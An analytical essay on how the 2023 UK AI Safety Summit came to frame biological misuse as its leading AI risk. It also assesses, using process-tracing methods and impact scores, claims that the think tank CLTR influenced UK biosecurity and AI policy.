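On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, mostly about process, such as agreeing on the risks and finding a way for countries to keep cooperating. Officials said the summit would focus on dangers that the most powerful AI systems created or made much worse. They gave one example, "the proliferation of access to information which could undermine biosecurity", and did not mention cyberattacks or loss of control.

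The phrase fits Sandbrink's concern about chatbots, but not his concern about specialised design tools.

Three weeks later officials set out the scope in a longer guide, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which they last edited on 31 October. They divided the risks into misuse, such as an attacker getting help from "new AI capabilities in biological or cyber-attacks", and loss of control over advanced systems. They also allowed for "specific narrow AI" with dangerous abilities, which could have covered a protein-design program, though they named no such tool.

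On the day the guide first came out, the Guardian reported in *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023) that fear of criminals or terrorists using AI to cause mass destruction would dominate the summit. British officials were already touring the world to win support for a joint statement about the dangers.

### Who prepared the summit, and whom they consulted

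Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, led the preparations. Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's two representatives, negotiated with other countries and the leading AI companies. Donelan met a cross-section of civil society groups at the end of August, but most of the formal consultation came later. The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society each held an official event between 11 and 25 October.

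The UK government's own account of this work, also called *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists those four partners and two more, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. It records 24 events involving hundreds of people, including a roundtable with think tanks. It names no biosecurity organisation and does not mention CLTR, though CLTR could have been at the think-tank roundtable.

People at these events talked about deepfakes, biased decisions, job losses, phishing scams and autonomous weapons. Biology comes up only at the end of the summary, where officials describe what the new AI Safety Institute will study. The summary covers many meetings in a few pages, so someone may have raised biological weapons without officials recording it. But the participants cannot have put biology on the agenda, because officials had fixed the scope before the events began. The Royal Society's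 event on AI risks across the sciences, where biology was most likely to be discussed, took place a week before the summit.

The example probably came from inside the government or from people who had its attention over the summer. Clifford had talked about biological weapons on television in June. In July Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told American senators that within two or three years a language model might be able to suggest how to carry out a large-scale biological attack, according to a WIRED report that AIPressRoom reproduced. CLTR or another biosecurity group could have encouraged officials in private, but officials did not need a specialist to suggest an idea that an AI company was already presenting to legislators.

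### The October papers

On 25 October, the UK government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which it said was meant to give the participants a common starting point. In the summary of misuse, officials wrote that AI might help people "perform cyberattacks, run disinformation campaigns and design biological or chemical weapons". Biology comes last in that sentence but first in the detailed discussion, under the heading "Dual Use Science risks", so the order is a rough guide at best to what officials thought most important.

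Officials wrote in the paper that chatbots could provide tailored scientific knowledge and some help with failed experiments, but that the effect of current systems was "still limited" and new laboratory work remained difficult. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the danger. Like Sandbrink, they noted that studies had not yet compared chatbots with an ordinary web search.

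In the paper's introduction, officials excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold from its scope, but they discussed AlphaFold's successor in the biology passage because a chatbot might operate such a tool for someone who could not use it alone. They noted that developers often release these specialised tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply.

Eight people reviewed the paper, including Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano of the taskforce's advisory board. None was known for work on biosecurity, but officials cited specialists in the footnotes. For biology, they relied most on a forthcoming report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, citing it six times. Their definition of biological design tools came from Sandbrink. They did not cite CLTR's own report in this passage, though it had come out a week earlier. They twice cited *Strengthening Resilience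 to AI Risk* (2023), which CLTR's AI staff appear to have helped write, but both citations concerned bias in automated decisions.

The UK government's companion paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, gives a different impression. It draws on intelligence assessments and names no contributors. It lists six significant risks, which do not include loss of control. The last is "weapon instruction", the risk that AI could "assemble knowledge on physical attacks", including attacks with "chemical, biological and radiological weapons".

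The analysts judged that digital crimes such as hacking, fraud and the creation of child abuse images were the most likely risks and would do the most harm by 2025. They thought terrorists' dependence on physical supplies would "almost certainly" (in British intelligence usage, a probability of at least 95 per cent) remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks. But they added that weapons had been getting easier to make and that AI could speed this up.

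The short horizon helps to explain why biology ranked so low. The paper covered about the next two years, the same period that Vallance had criticised in the national risk assessment. Over two years, a rare catastrophe will usually look less important than everyday fraud.

A third paper, on risks further into the future, came from the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. In the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, officials wrote that they had consulted more than 70 experts for that report and the summit paper. They had worked quickly and warned that they might have missed some evidence or points of view.

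### Sunak changes the order

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) presented the new papers as "a stark warning". He began his list of dangers with the possibility that "AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons", followed by terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child abuse. He put loss of control last and said it might happen "in the most unlikely but extreme cases".

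Sunak told his audience that the analysis included an assessment by the intelligence services, but not that the assessment put digital crime at the top of its list and weapons at the bottom. He may have been ranking the dangers by how many people they could kill, which would be reasonable. But a listener would probably have assumed that the intelligence services ranked them in the same order.

Starting with weapons also suited the policy Sunak was announcing. He argued that Britain needed a public institute to test AI models because "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He could make that case much more easily for biological weapons than for biased recruitment software, which a university or an ordinary regulator can examine. Proposing to test models also let him respond to a frightening danger without passing a law, which he still did not want to do.

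### The misuse roundtable

The first discussion on the summit programme was about misuse, which the UK government described as "including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity". François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the discussion. According to his summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), GPT-4 and similar systems "make it slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks". His examples were cyberattacks and "designing biological or chemical weapons".

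This claim is stronger than the one in the discussion paper a week earlier, when officials did not know whether chatbots added anything to a web search. The RAND and OpenAI trials, published a few months later, neither confirmed nor ruled out a slight effect. The roundtable may have been right, but it had little published evidence for the biological half of its claim.

It is unclear whether a biosecurity specialist took part, because the government named the chair of each discussion but not the other participants. Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, took part for the organisation on the first day, rather than Cassidy Nelson, its head of biosecurity. Another organisation or a national delegation could have sent a biologist.

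Specialist knowledge may have reached the roundtable another way, through the taskforce. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, told MPs a week later that the taskforce had opened the discussions by presenting its early findings, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He added that much of this work had not been peer reviewed. Two weeks before the summit, the taskforce had announced its contract with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose staff might have contributed to the presentation on misuse. In a report to Parliament, the government also credited the demonstrations with informing the participants, but did not describe what they contained.

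Officials evidently brought some of the conclusions in the chairs' summaries with them, so the summaries are not a pure record of debate either. The roundtable on loss of control concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI. The rest of that sentence is almost identical to one from the Government Office for Science that City AM's *No10* had quoted before the summit began.

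### What the Declaration left out

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the summit's joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They described two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", and said they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The UK government's press release also mentioned biotechnology. The Declaration does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or terrorists.

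On 8 November Clifford told MPs that the Declaration discussed "whether the technology can help a terrorist to build a bioweapon". He may have been explaining what the negotiators had in mind, but they had agreed on the much vaguer word "biotechnology", which is also the name of an industry that most of them wanted to encourage. The vague wording may have been needed to get so many governments, including China's, to sign. The negotiations were private, so it is equally possible that nobody asked for anything stronger.

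Biology is almost absent from the public record of the second day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the ministers' discussions, covering skills, healthcare, farming and fake videos before elections, but not biological misuse. Meanwhile, Sunak chaired a smaller session with allied countries and nine AI companies, where the companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release for the most extreme risks, which would include help with biological attacks.

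| Document | Place of biological or chemical misuse | Place of loss of control | Sources or reviewers credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives, 4 September | The only example | Absent | None |
| Scope guide, 25 September | First example of misuse, just before cyberattacks | Second of two categories | None |
| Discussion paper, 25 October | First topic under misuse, before cyberattacks | Last of three headings | Eight reviewers; Nuclear Threat Initiative and Sandbrink in the footnotes |
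| Assessment to 2025, October | Last of six risks; cyberattacks first | Absent | Intelligence assessments and unnamed experts |
| Sunak's speech, 26 October | First | Last | The intelligence services; the AI experts' statement on extinction |
| Misuse roundtable, 1 November | After cyberattacks | A separate roundtable | The chair |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | "Biotechnology", after cybersecurity | Named after misuse | The countries represented |

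### Why biology was useful to the organisers

A biological attack is easy to imagine, and everyone at Bletchley had just lived through a pandemic. To worry about losing control of AI, a minister has to accept a chain of claims about systems that do not exist yet. When MPs asked Clifford what the summit had meant by safety, he soon gave the example of a terrorist with a bioweapon.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government, he described three groups of participants. One feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Another, in which Meta was prominent, saw few serious dangers. Martin put himself in the middle with the "securo-pragmatists", who saw AI as a good technology with separate, manageable problems. Some, such as disinformation and bias, had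 already arrived. He gave larger cyberattacks and easier access to "dangerous bio-weapons" as examples of those on their way.

The bioweapons example therefore persuaded people who did not believe AI would cause human extinction, but not everyone saw it as an equally practical concern. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, said in London on 1 November that governments should deal with "the full spectrum" of AI risks. In Quartz's paraphrase, she contrasted this with a focus on existential threats such as huge cyberattacks and bioweapons made with AI, whereas Martin had counted bioweapons among the manageable security problems.

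Misuse also suited the way governments already worked. Police and intelligence agencies were used to dealing with attackers, and Clifford told MPs that the testing was mainly about misuse. Martin's argument only partly supports this. He thought there was "no single such thing as AI safety", because job losses, disinformation and military AI each needed a different response. If he was right, the people who already dealt with pathogens were the natural choice to handle the risks from AI and pathogens. The government instead gave the testing to a new AI body, which then had to borrow or hire biologists.

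The organisers could also hope that countries would agree about biology, since no government at the summit had an interest in helping terrorists to make a virus. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expected agreement on preventing dangerous biological agents to be "reasonably easy to reach". In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, he said that the countries at Bletchley had joined the treaty banning biological weapons. Israel, which attended, has not, but this hardly affects his argument. Cybersecurity was more awkward because American officials saw China as a leading source of attacks, so the discussion covered only criminals and terrorists.

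The discussion of loss of control was much less settled. Participants in that roundtable agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but could not say whether anyone would ever build a system able to escape human control. They suggested that a pause in some AI development might be suitable, but that it would depend on governments stopping others from ignoring it.

Clifford's account of the negotiations fits Frank's view fairly well. Clifford did not describe individual contributions, but he told MPs that the hardest questions were whether companies should release models for anyone to download, how broadly to define safety, and what to do about the gap between the few countries that make advanced AI and the many that only use it. His list did not include biological misuse, but it did not include loss of control either, so biology may not have been the only subject on which the countries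 could agree on wording.

Participants agreed on the danger but not on what to do about it. The dispute over downloadable models matters a great deal for biology, because a company cannot withdraw such a model if it turns out to help with weapons. Participants in another roundtable made this point about dangerous abilities in general and then asked for more discussion. China signed the Declaration, but the organisers did not invite it to the session on testing. Clifford explained that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and that such intrusive tests required long-standing security ties between the countries involved.

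In the United States, President Biden separately signed a long executive order on AI days before the summit. Frank noted that biosecurity was one of the few subjects it treated specifically. Developers would have to report models trained mainly on biological sequences at a lower threshold of computing power than other models. The rule was aimed at the specialised tools that Bletchley had mostly set aside, but it would have caught only the larger ones. Some of the best needed little computing power, as CLTR later pointed out.

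### "Co-optation" and the guest list

Critics thought the summit's attention to future catastrophes came at the expense of people AI was already harming. Frank reported for CSIS that groups from civil rights campaigners to the labour movement feared politicians were abandoning their causes. Some saw the narrow scope as a "co-optation of AI safety by powerful corporate interests". Bletchley had room for only about 100 participants, so most of the civil society organisations that had come for the summit met at the British Library in London.

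Academics made related complaints after Sunak's speech. Computer Weekly reported that experts thought the government was emphasising speculative catastrophes over harms AI was already causing. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, warned that extrapolation is "a very inexact process". Harris illustrated the complaint with the example of an elderly man removed from his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, asking, "is that not existential for him?"

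The organisers answered that other international bodies already dealt with these harms, and that they wanted a small meeting so it could concentrate on frontier AI. In the UK government's scope guide, officials listed the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 among those bodies, and wrote that bias, misinformation and job losses were better handled there or in each country's domestic policy.

They also replied that the summit had covered present harms. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that reports had "massively oversold" the split between campaigners on present harms and technical groups worried about extinction, and that the published list of civil society guests did not fit either description. Clifford described a demonstration in which a chatbot gave less ambitious advice when a user seemed to be working class. One of the four opening roundtables was about AI's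 effects on society, and its chair's summary called the risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

The two answers are hard to reconcile, since the first explains why the summit left these harms to others and the second is that it did not. The evidence from the roundtables makes the second more convincing about what was discussed, but it does less to answer the groups that were left out. They could attend some of the 24 preparatory events, but by then officials had already decided what the summit was about.

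Martin's experience in cybersecurity suggests a more practical objection. He wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that governments had once worried about a "Cyber 9/11" and paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He was warning against too much concern about human extinction, but concern about a rare biological attack could also distract governments from more common harms. In November 2023 the evidence that chatbots would help with such an attack was weak. It has grown much stronger since, so preparing early looks wiser now than anyone could have proved then.

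The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by Bengio, which gave outside specialists a more regular way to contribute. The UK government (2025) listed CLTR in the acknowledgements of the first full edition, along with many companies and research organisations. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the second edition found growing concern about AI's role in biological weapons, which the Declaration had not named directly.

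## Checking the claims of influence

### Who has claimed what

The most specific claims for CLTR's influence come from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In its August 2023 profile of the think tank, it told donors that CLTR had "a proven track record of influencing UK policy on extreme risks". It credited CLTR with contributing to the Defence AI Strategy, a longer horizon for the national risk assessment and the new exercise on chronic risks. It also wrote that the refreshed Biological Security Strategy had "relied on CLTR's expertise and network".

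Founders Pledge mentioned the AI summit only as a sign that British policy matters abroad, and so as an opportunity for a think tank in London. It did not credit CLTR with the summit. It had an interest in the successes it did credit to CLTR, because they justified its recommendation of the think tank. It probably also got much of its information from CLTR, since few other people knew what the think tank had told officials.

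The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has a more obvious motive in its annual reports, which is to attract funding. On the page introducing its *Annual Report 2022*, it advertised its position "in the heart of Whitehall" but named no policy it had changed. It announced its 2023 report in November 2024, in a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces on its *2023 Annual Report* page. In the post, CLTR called 2023 "pivotal" and noted that Britain had become a world leader in AI safety and published an ambitious biosecurity strategy, but it did not take credit for either development. It also gave an address for potential donors. Longterm Wiki's own summary of the report mentions "contributions to the AI Safety Summit", which could mean anything from attending a roundtable to drafting the agenda.

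Open Philanthropy had the most money at stake and claimed the least influence for CLTR. It described CLTR's mission on its grant page and noted that the work fell within two of its interests, AI and biosecurity, but did not mention any policy that CLTR had influenced.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Nobody can compare Britain with an otherwise identical country that had no CLTR. In a paper excerpted by BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess public programmes, Melanie Punton and Katharina Welle wrote that evaluations based on such comparisons are often poorly suited to advocacy. Campaigners cannot predict how change will come about, and their goals shift as they work.

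Researchers can use process tracing to examine a single decision. They list the possible explanations and work out what evidence each would have left behind. Mahoney (2012) explains in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* that an explanation has to pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing does not prove it. A "smoking gun" comes close to proving an explanation, but its absence does not rule the explanation out. *Qualitative Methods*, a guide for evaluators, calls the first kind of evidence what they "need to find" and the second what they would "love to find".

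Suppose a think tank says it persuaded ministers to set up a vaccine reserve. The claim fails if the think tank first proposed the reserve after ministers had decided on it. An email from the minister's office telling the officials drafting the policy to use a paragraph from the think tank would be very strong evidence for the claim. Most such emails never become public, so failing to find one does little to disprove it.

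Mahoney adds that the difficulty of a test matters. If twenty organisations had proposed a vaccine reserve, all twenty would pass the hoop test, and passing would add very little support to each one's claim of influence. It would count for much more if only one organisation had proposed the reserve. Mahoney uses the term "straw in the wind" for evidence that points one way without settling the matter. Most evidence about think tanks is of this kind. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely find evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out the others.

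### Sam Hilton's scores

Process tracing can show whether an adviser contributed to a decision, but not how valuable the contribution was. Sam Hilton tried to estimate the value of contributions by the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group of MPs and peers who want the government to plan for the long term. Hilton ran its secretariat from 2019 to early 2021 and then helped part-time.

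Hilton posts online as weeatquince, and sets out the method in weeatquince (2025), *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. Each policy change gets three scores:

- **Size:** low, medium or high, depending on how far the change advances the group's long-term goals.
- **Share of credit:** the percentage of the useful work by outsiders that the group did. The shares of all the organisations involved must add up to 100 per cent.
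- **Counterfactual:** the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. If it had a 40 per cent chance of happening anyway, the score is 60 per cent.

Counterfactual scores can add up to far more than 100 per cent. If ten organisations each took a step without which the policy would have failed, each can claim 100 per cent. A donor who added up their claims would count the same success ten times, so the share of credit is useful as well.

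In an invented example, the vaccine reserve is worth 100 points. The think tank did half the outside campaigning, so its share of credit is 50 per cent. There was a 40 per cent chance that ministers would have set up the reserve without it, so on average its work added 60 points. Then an old memo shows that the health department had already asked the Treasury for the money. The chance that the reserve would have happened anyway rises to 90 per cent, and the value of the think tank's work falls from 60 points to 10. Its share of credit is still 50 per cent, and it can truthfully keep quoting that figure to donors.

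*APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) provides a real example of this problem. The secretariat had written a paper on how Britain manages risk, and in March 2021 the government promised in its Integrated Review to review its approach to risk assessment. Hilton had a letter from the Deputy National Security Adviser saying that his work had contributed to the Integrated Review. The letter is nearly conclusive evidence that officials used his work, but it does not show that they would have done nothing without it.

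Before writing the paper, Brian and Hilton would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at under 10 per cent. They raised this to about a third because success had come so easily that officials might already have been planning one. They advised other campaigners to seek changes they were likely to win. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but some of those changes would have happened anyway, so any adviser who chooses targets well will find it hard to tell how much difference they made.

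### Five years later

In December 2025 Hilton reassessed the group's main successes and changed several of the scores. The table gives size, share of credit and counterfactual, in that order.

| Policy change | Scores in 2021 | Scores in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK government's promise to review risk assessment (in 2025, scored together with a new House of Lords committee on risk) | High, 85%, 67% | Medium, 50%, 67% |
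| Scottish Government's plan for a Future Generations Commissioner | Medium, 95%, 95% | Low, 45%, 95% |

The Scottish commissioner had not been created and looked unlikely to be. The changes in Whitehall were real but "incremental, although not transformative". Hilton gave the group less credit mainly because other organisations, including CLTR in the British case, had kept up the pressure after it moved on. Hilton had feared that the gains would disappear without the group's own follow-up work, and was pleased that others had done it.

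In 2021, Brian and Hilton estimated that the group achieved a major policy success for every £35,000 it spent. That estimate looks generous in light of the later scores. Founders Pledge published its CLTR profile only two months after the Biological Security Strategy came out, too early to know which promises officials would keep. Three years later, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2026) still added new commitments for the year ahead.

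Hilton also criticised policy groups, even those close to effective altruism, for often presenting evidence of work, such as the number of meetings held or newspaper mentions, as if it were impact. Hilton thought funders should demand better evidence, but funders use this kind too. Founders Pledge's profile *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* recommended Hilton's own group and cited well-attended evidence sessions, a Nobel laureate among the speakers and "significant press attention".

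Founders Pledge was more careful with CLTR. It listed the think tank's newspaper articles and evidence to Parliament as activities, separately from policy changes. A UK Parliament transcript shows that James Ginns of CLTR was one of four witnesses at a hearing on the Resilience Framework, but not that any official acted on his evidence.

Several efforts may have contributed to the longer horizon for the risk assessment, but they cannot each deserve most of the credit. Founders Pledge listed the change among CLTR's contributions. Hilton pointed out that the parliamentary group's paper had also called for it, while the Cabinet Office credited the engineers' review and the House of Lords inquiry. The parliamentary group had worked with Lord Rees to help bring about that inquiry, according to the 2020 impact report by the APPG for Future Generations. CLTR was helping the same group to approach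 the government about risk management. Hilton is not a neutral judge of CLTR, having contributed to *Future Proof*.

### Advice behind closed doors

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says that much of its work consists of workshops, briefings and reports for the government. Officials have good reason to keep such conversations private, because they want to discuss half-formed ideas without the press reporting them.

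This secrecy can hide real influence. If an adviser persuades an official to delete a bad paragraph, outsiders have nothing to find. Jacobs (2013), a political scientist, describes a similar problem in studying how ideas affect decisions. The effect occurs in a "black box", inside people's heads or in private discussions, and the ideas often arrive alongside other plausible causes. For example, a minister may hear about AI risk from both a think tank and a technology company in the same week.

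Secrecy can also make advisers look more influential than they were. They can tell donors about a briefing that went well and leave out the ones officials ignored. Civil servants who remember events differently will rarely contradict them in public, and a thank-you letter takes an official little effort, so it is weak evidence of influence. Because other private advice is also hidden, a think tank may get credit for a decision that followed a company's phone call or a classified report.

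According to TASO's *Process tracing*, a briefing for education researchers, evidence against an explanation should make researchers doubt it, but missing evidence should only limit how confident they can be that it is true. Government files from 2023 will normally reach the National Archives in about 2043, so outsiders will have to accept that limit for some time.

### Did advisers shape the biosecurity strategy?

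The advisers gave officials their proposals well before the strategy came out, so they meet a basic requirement for having influenced it (a "hoop test"). But this is only weak evidence of influence, since most of the successful proposals had several supporters.

The Biosecurity Leadership Council is a stricter test of the advisers' influence because the idea was so specific. Minutes or a draft showing that an official took the idea from their 2019 submission would nearly prove the claim, but no such document is public.

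Rose and colleagues claimed less for themselves than Founders Pledge claimed for CLTR. They wrote that the government's commitments "reflect our organisations' respective recommendations", which would be true even if officials had reached the same conclusions independently. They also shared the credit with Cambridge and the other organisations involved. To show that the strategy "relied on" CLTR, Founders Pledge would need evidence that officials could not easily have found the same advice elsewhere.

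The advisers very probably shaped parts of the strategy. There is much less reason to think that the strategy as a whole depended on them, since the government had promised to refresh it anyway.

### Did they put AI on the risk list?

Founders Pledge did not claim this, and the claim fails the first test for the National Risk Register because AI was not among the 89 acute risks listed in August 2023. Hilton found that the public register still omitted AI in December 2025, but said officials might have included it in the classified version.

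The claim could still be true if the "risk list" means the separate analysis of chronic risks that the government published in July 2025. The dates fit, because CLTR had sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments more than a year earlier. But TASO warns against saving an explanation by changing it to suit the facts. The more someone changes an explanation, the more important it is to find new evidence for it.

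The new version has an obvious alternative explanation, since by spring 2024, after Bletchley, officials were very unlikely to leave AI out of the analysis, with or without CLTR. CLTR is more likely to have affected what they wrote about it. For example, a think tank with both AI and biosecurity staff might have contributed the line in the AI entry that links frontier AI to bioweapons. If one of the commentaries was about AI, CLTR could help settle the matter by publishing it, with the Cabinet Office's permission, so that readers could look for its suggestions in the final text.

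### Did they bring about the summit's focus on misuse?

For this claim to be true, someone at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) must have pressed officials to focus on misuse before 4 September 2023, when the government published the summit's objectives. CLTR had access to officials before then. Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, spent much of her time advising them, according to TIME. On 30 August she posted a note called "Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit" on CLTR's website.

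But the advice she described in public was rather different. She told TIME that she wanted the summit to produce commitments that held companies to account, instead of "pinky promises". She had encouraged officials to involve experts in AI ethics. She was also "almost worrying" that the attention to extreme risks had "gone too far", while inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power got too little. These remarks suggest that she was not trying to put bioweapons at the top of the agenda, but they are weak evidence, because CLTR's biosecurity team may have been giving officials different advice.

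The summit papers cite one piece of CLTR's work, a briefing paper it published that August with the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. In it, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), including Whittlestone, set out a framework for the government's approach to AI risk. Officials cited the briefing in their discussion paper for the summit, but not when discussing biological misuse.

The fact that CLTR's supporters did not credit it with the summit's focus on misuse is weak evidence too. Founders Pledge could not have done so in its profile, which it wrote before the government announced the summit's scope. CLTR could have claimed credit when it announced its annual report in November 2024, and a think tank looking for donors would have liked to claim such a success. But it may have promised officials not to discuss its advice.

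A private briefing from the summer of 2023 would nearly prove the claim if it recommended biological misuse as the summit's main example in words that officials then used. To show that the idea started with CLTR, the briefing would have to date from before early June, when Matt Clifford was already talking about AI and biological weapons on television.
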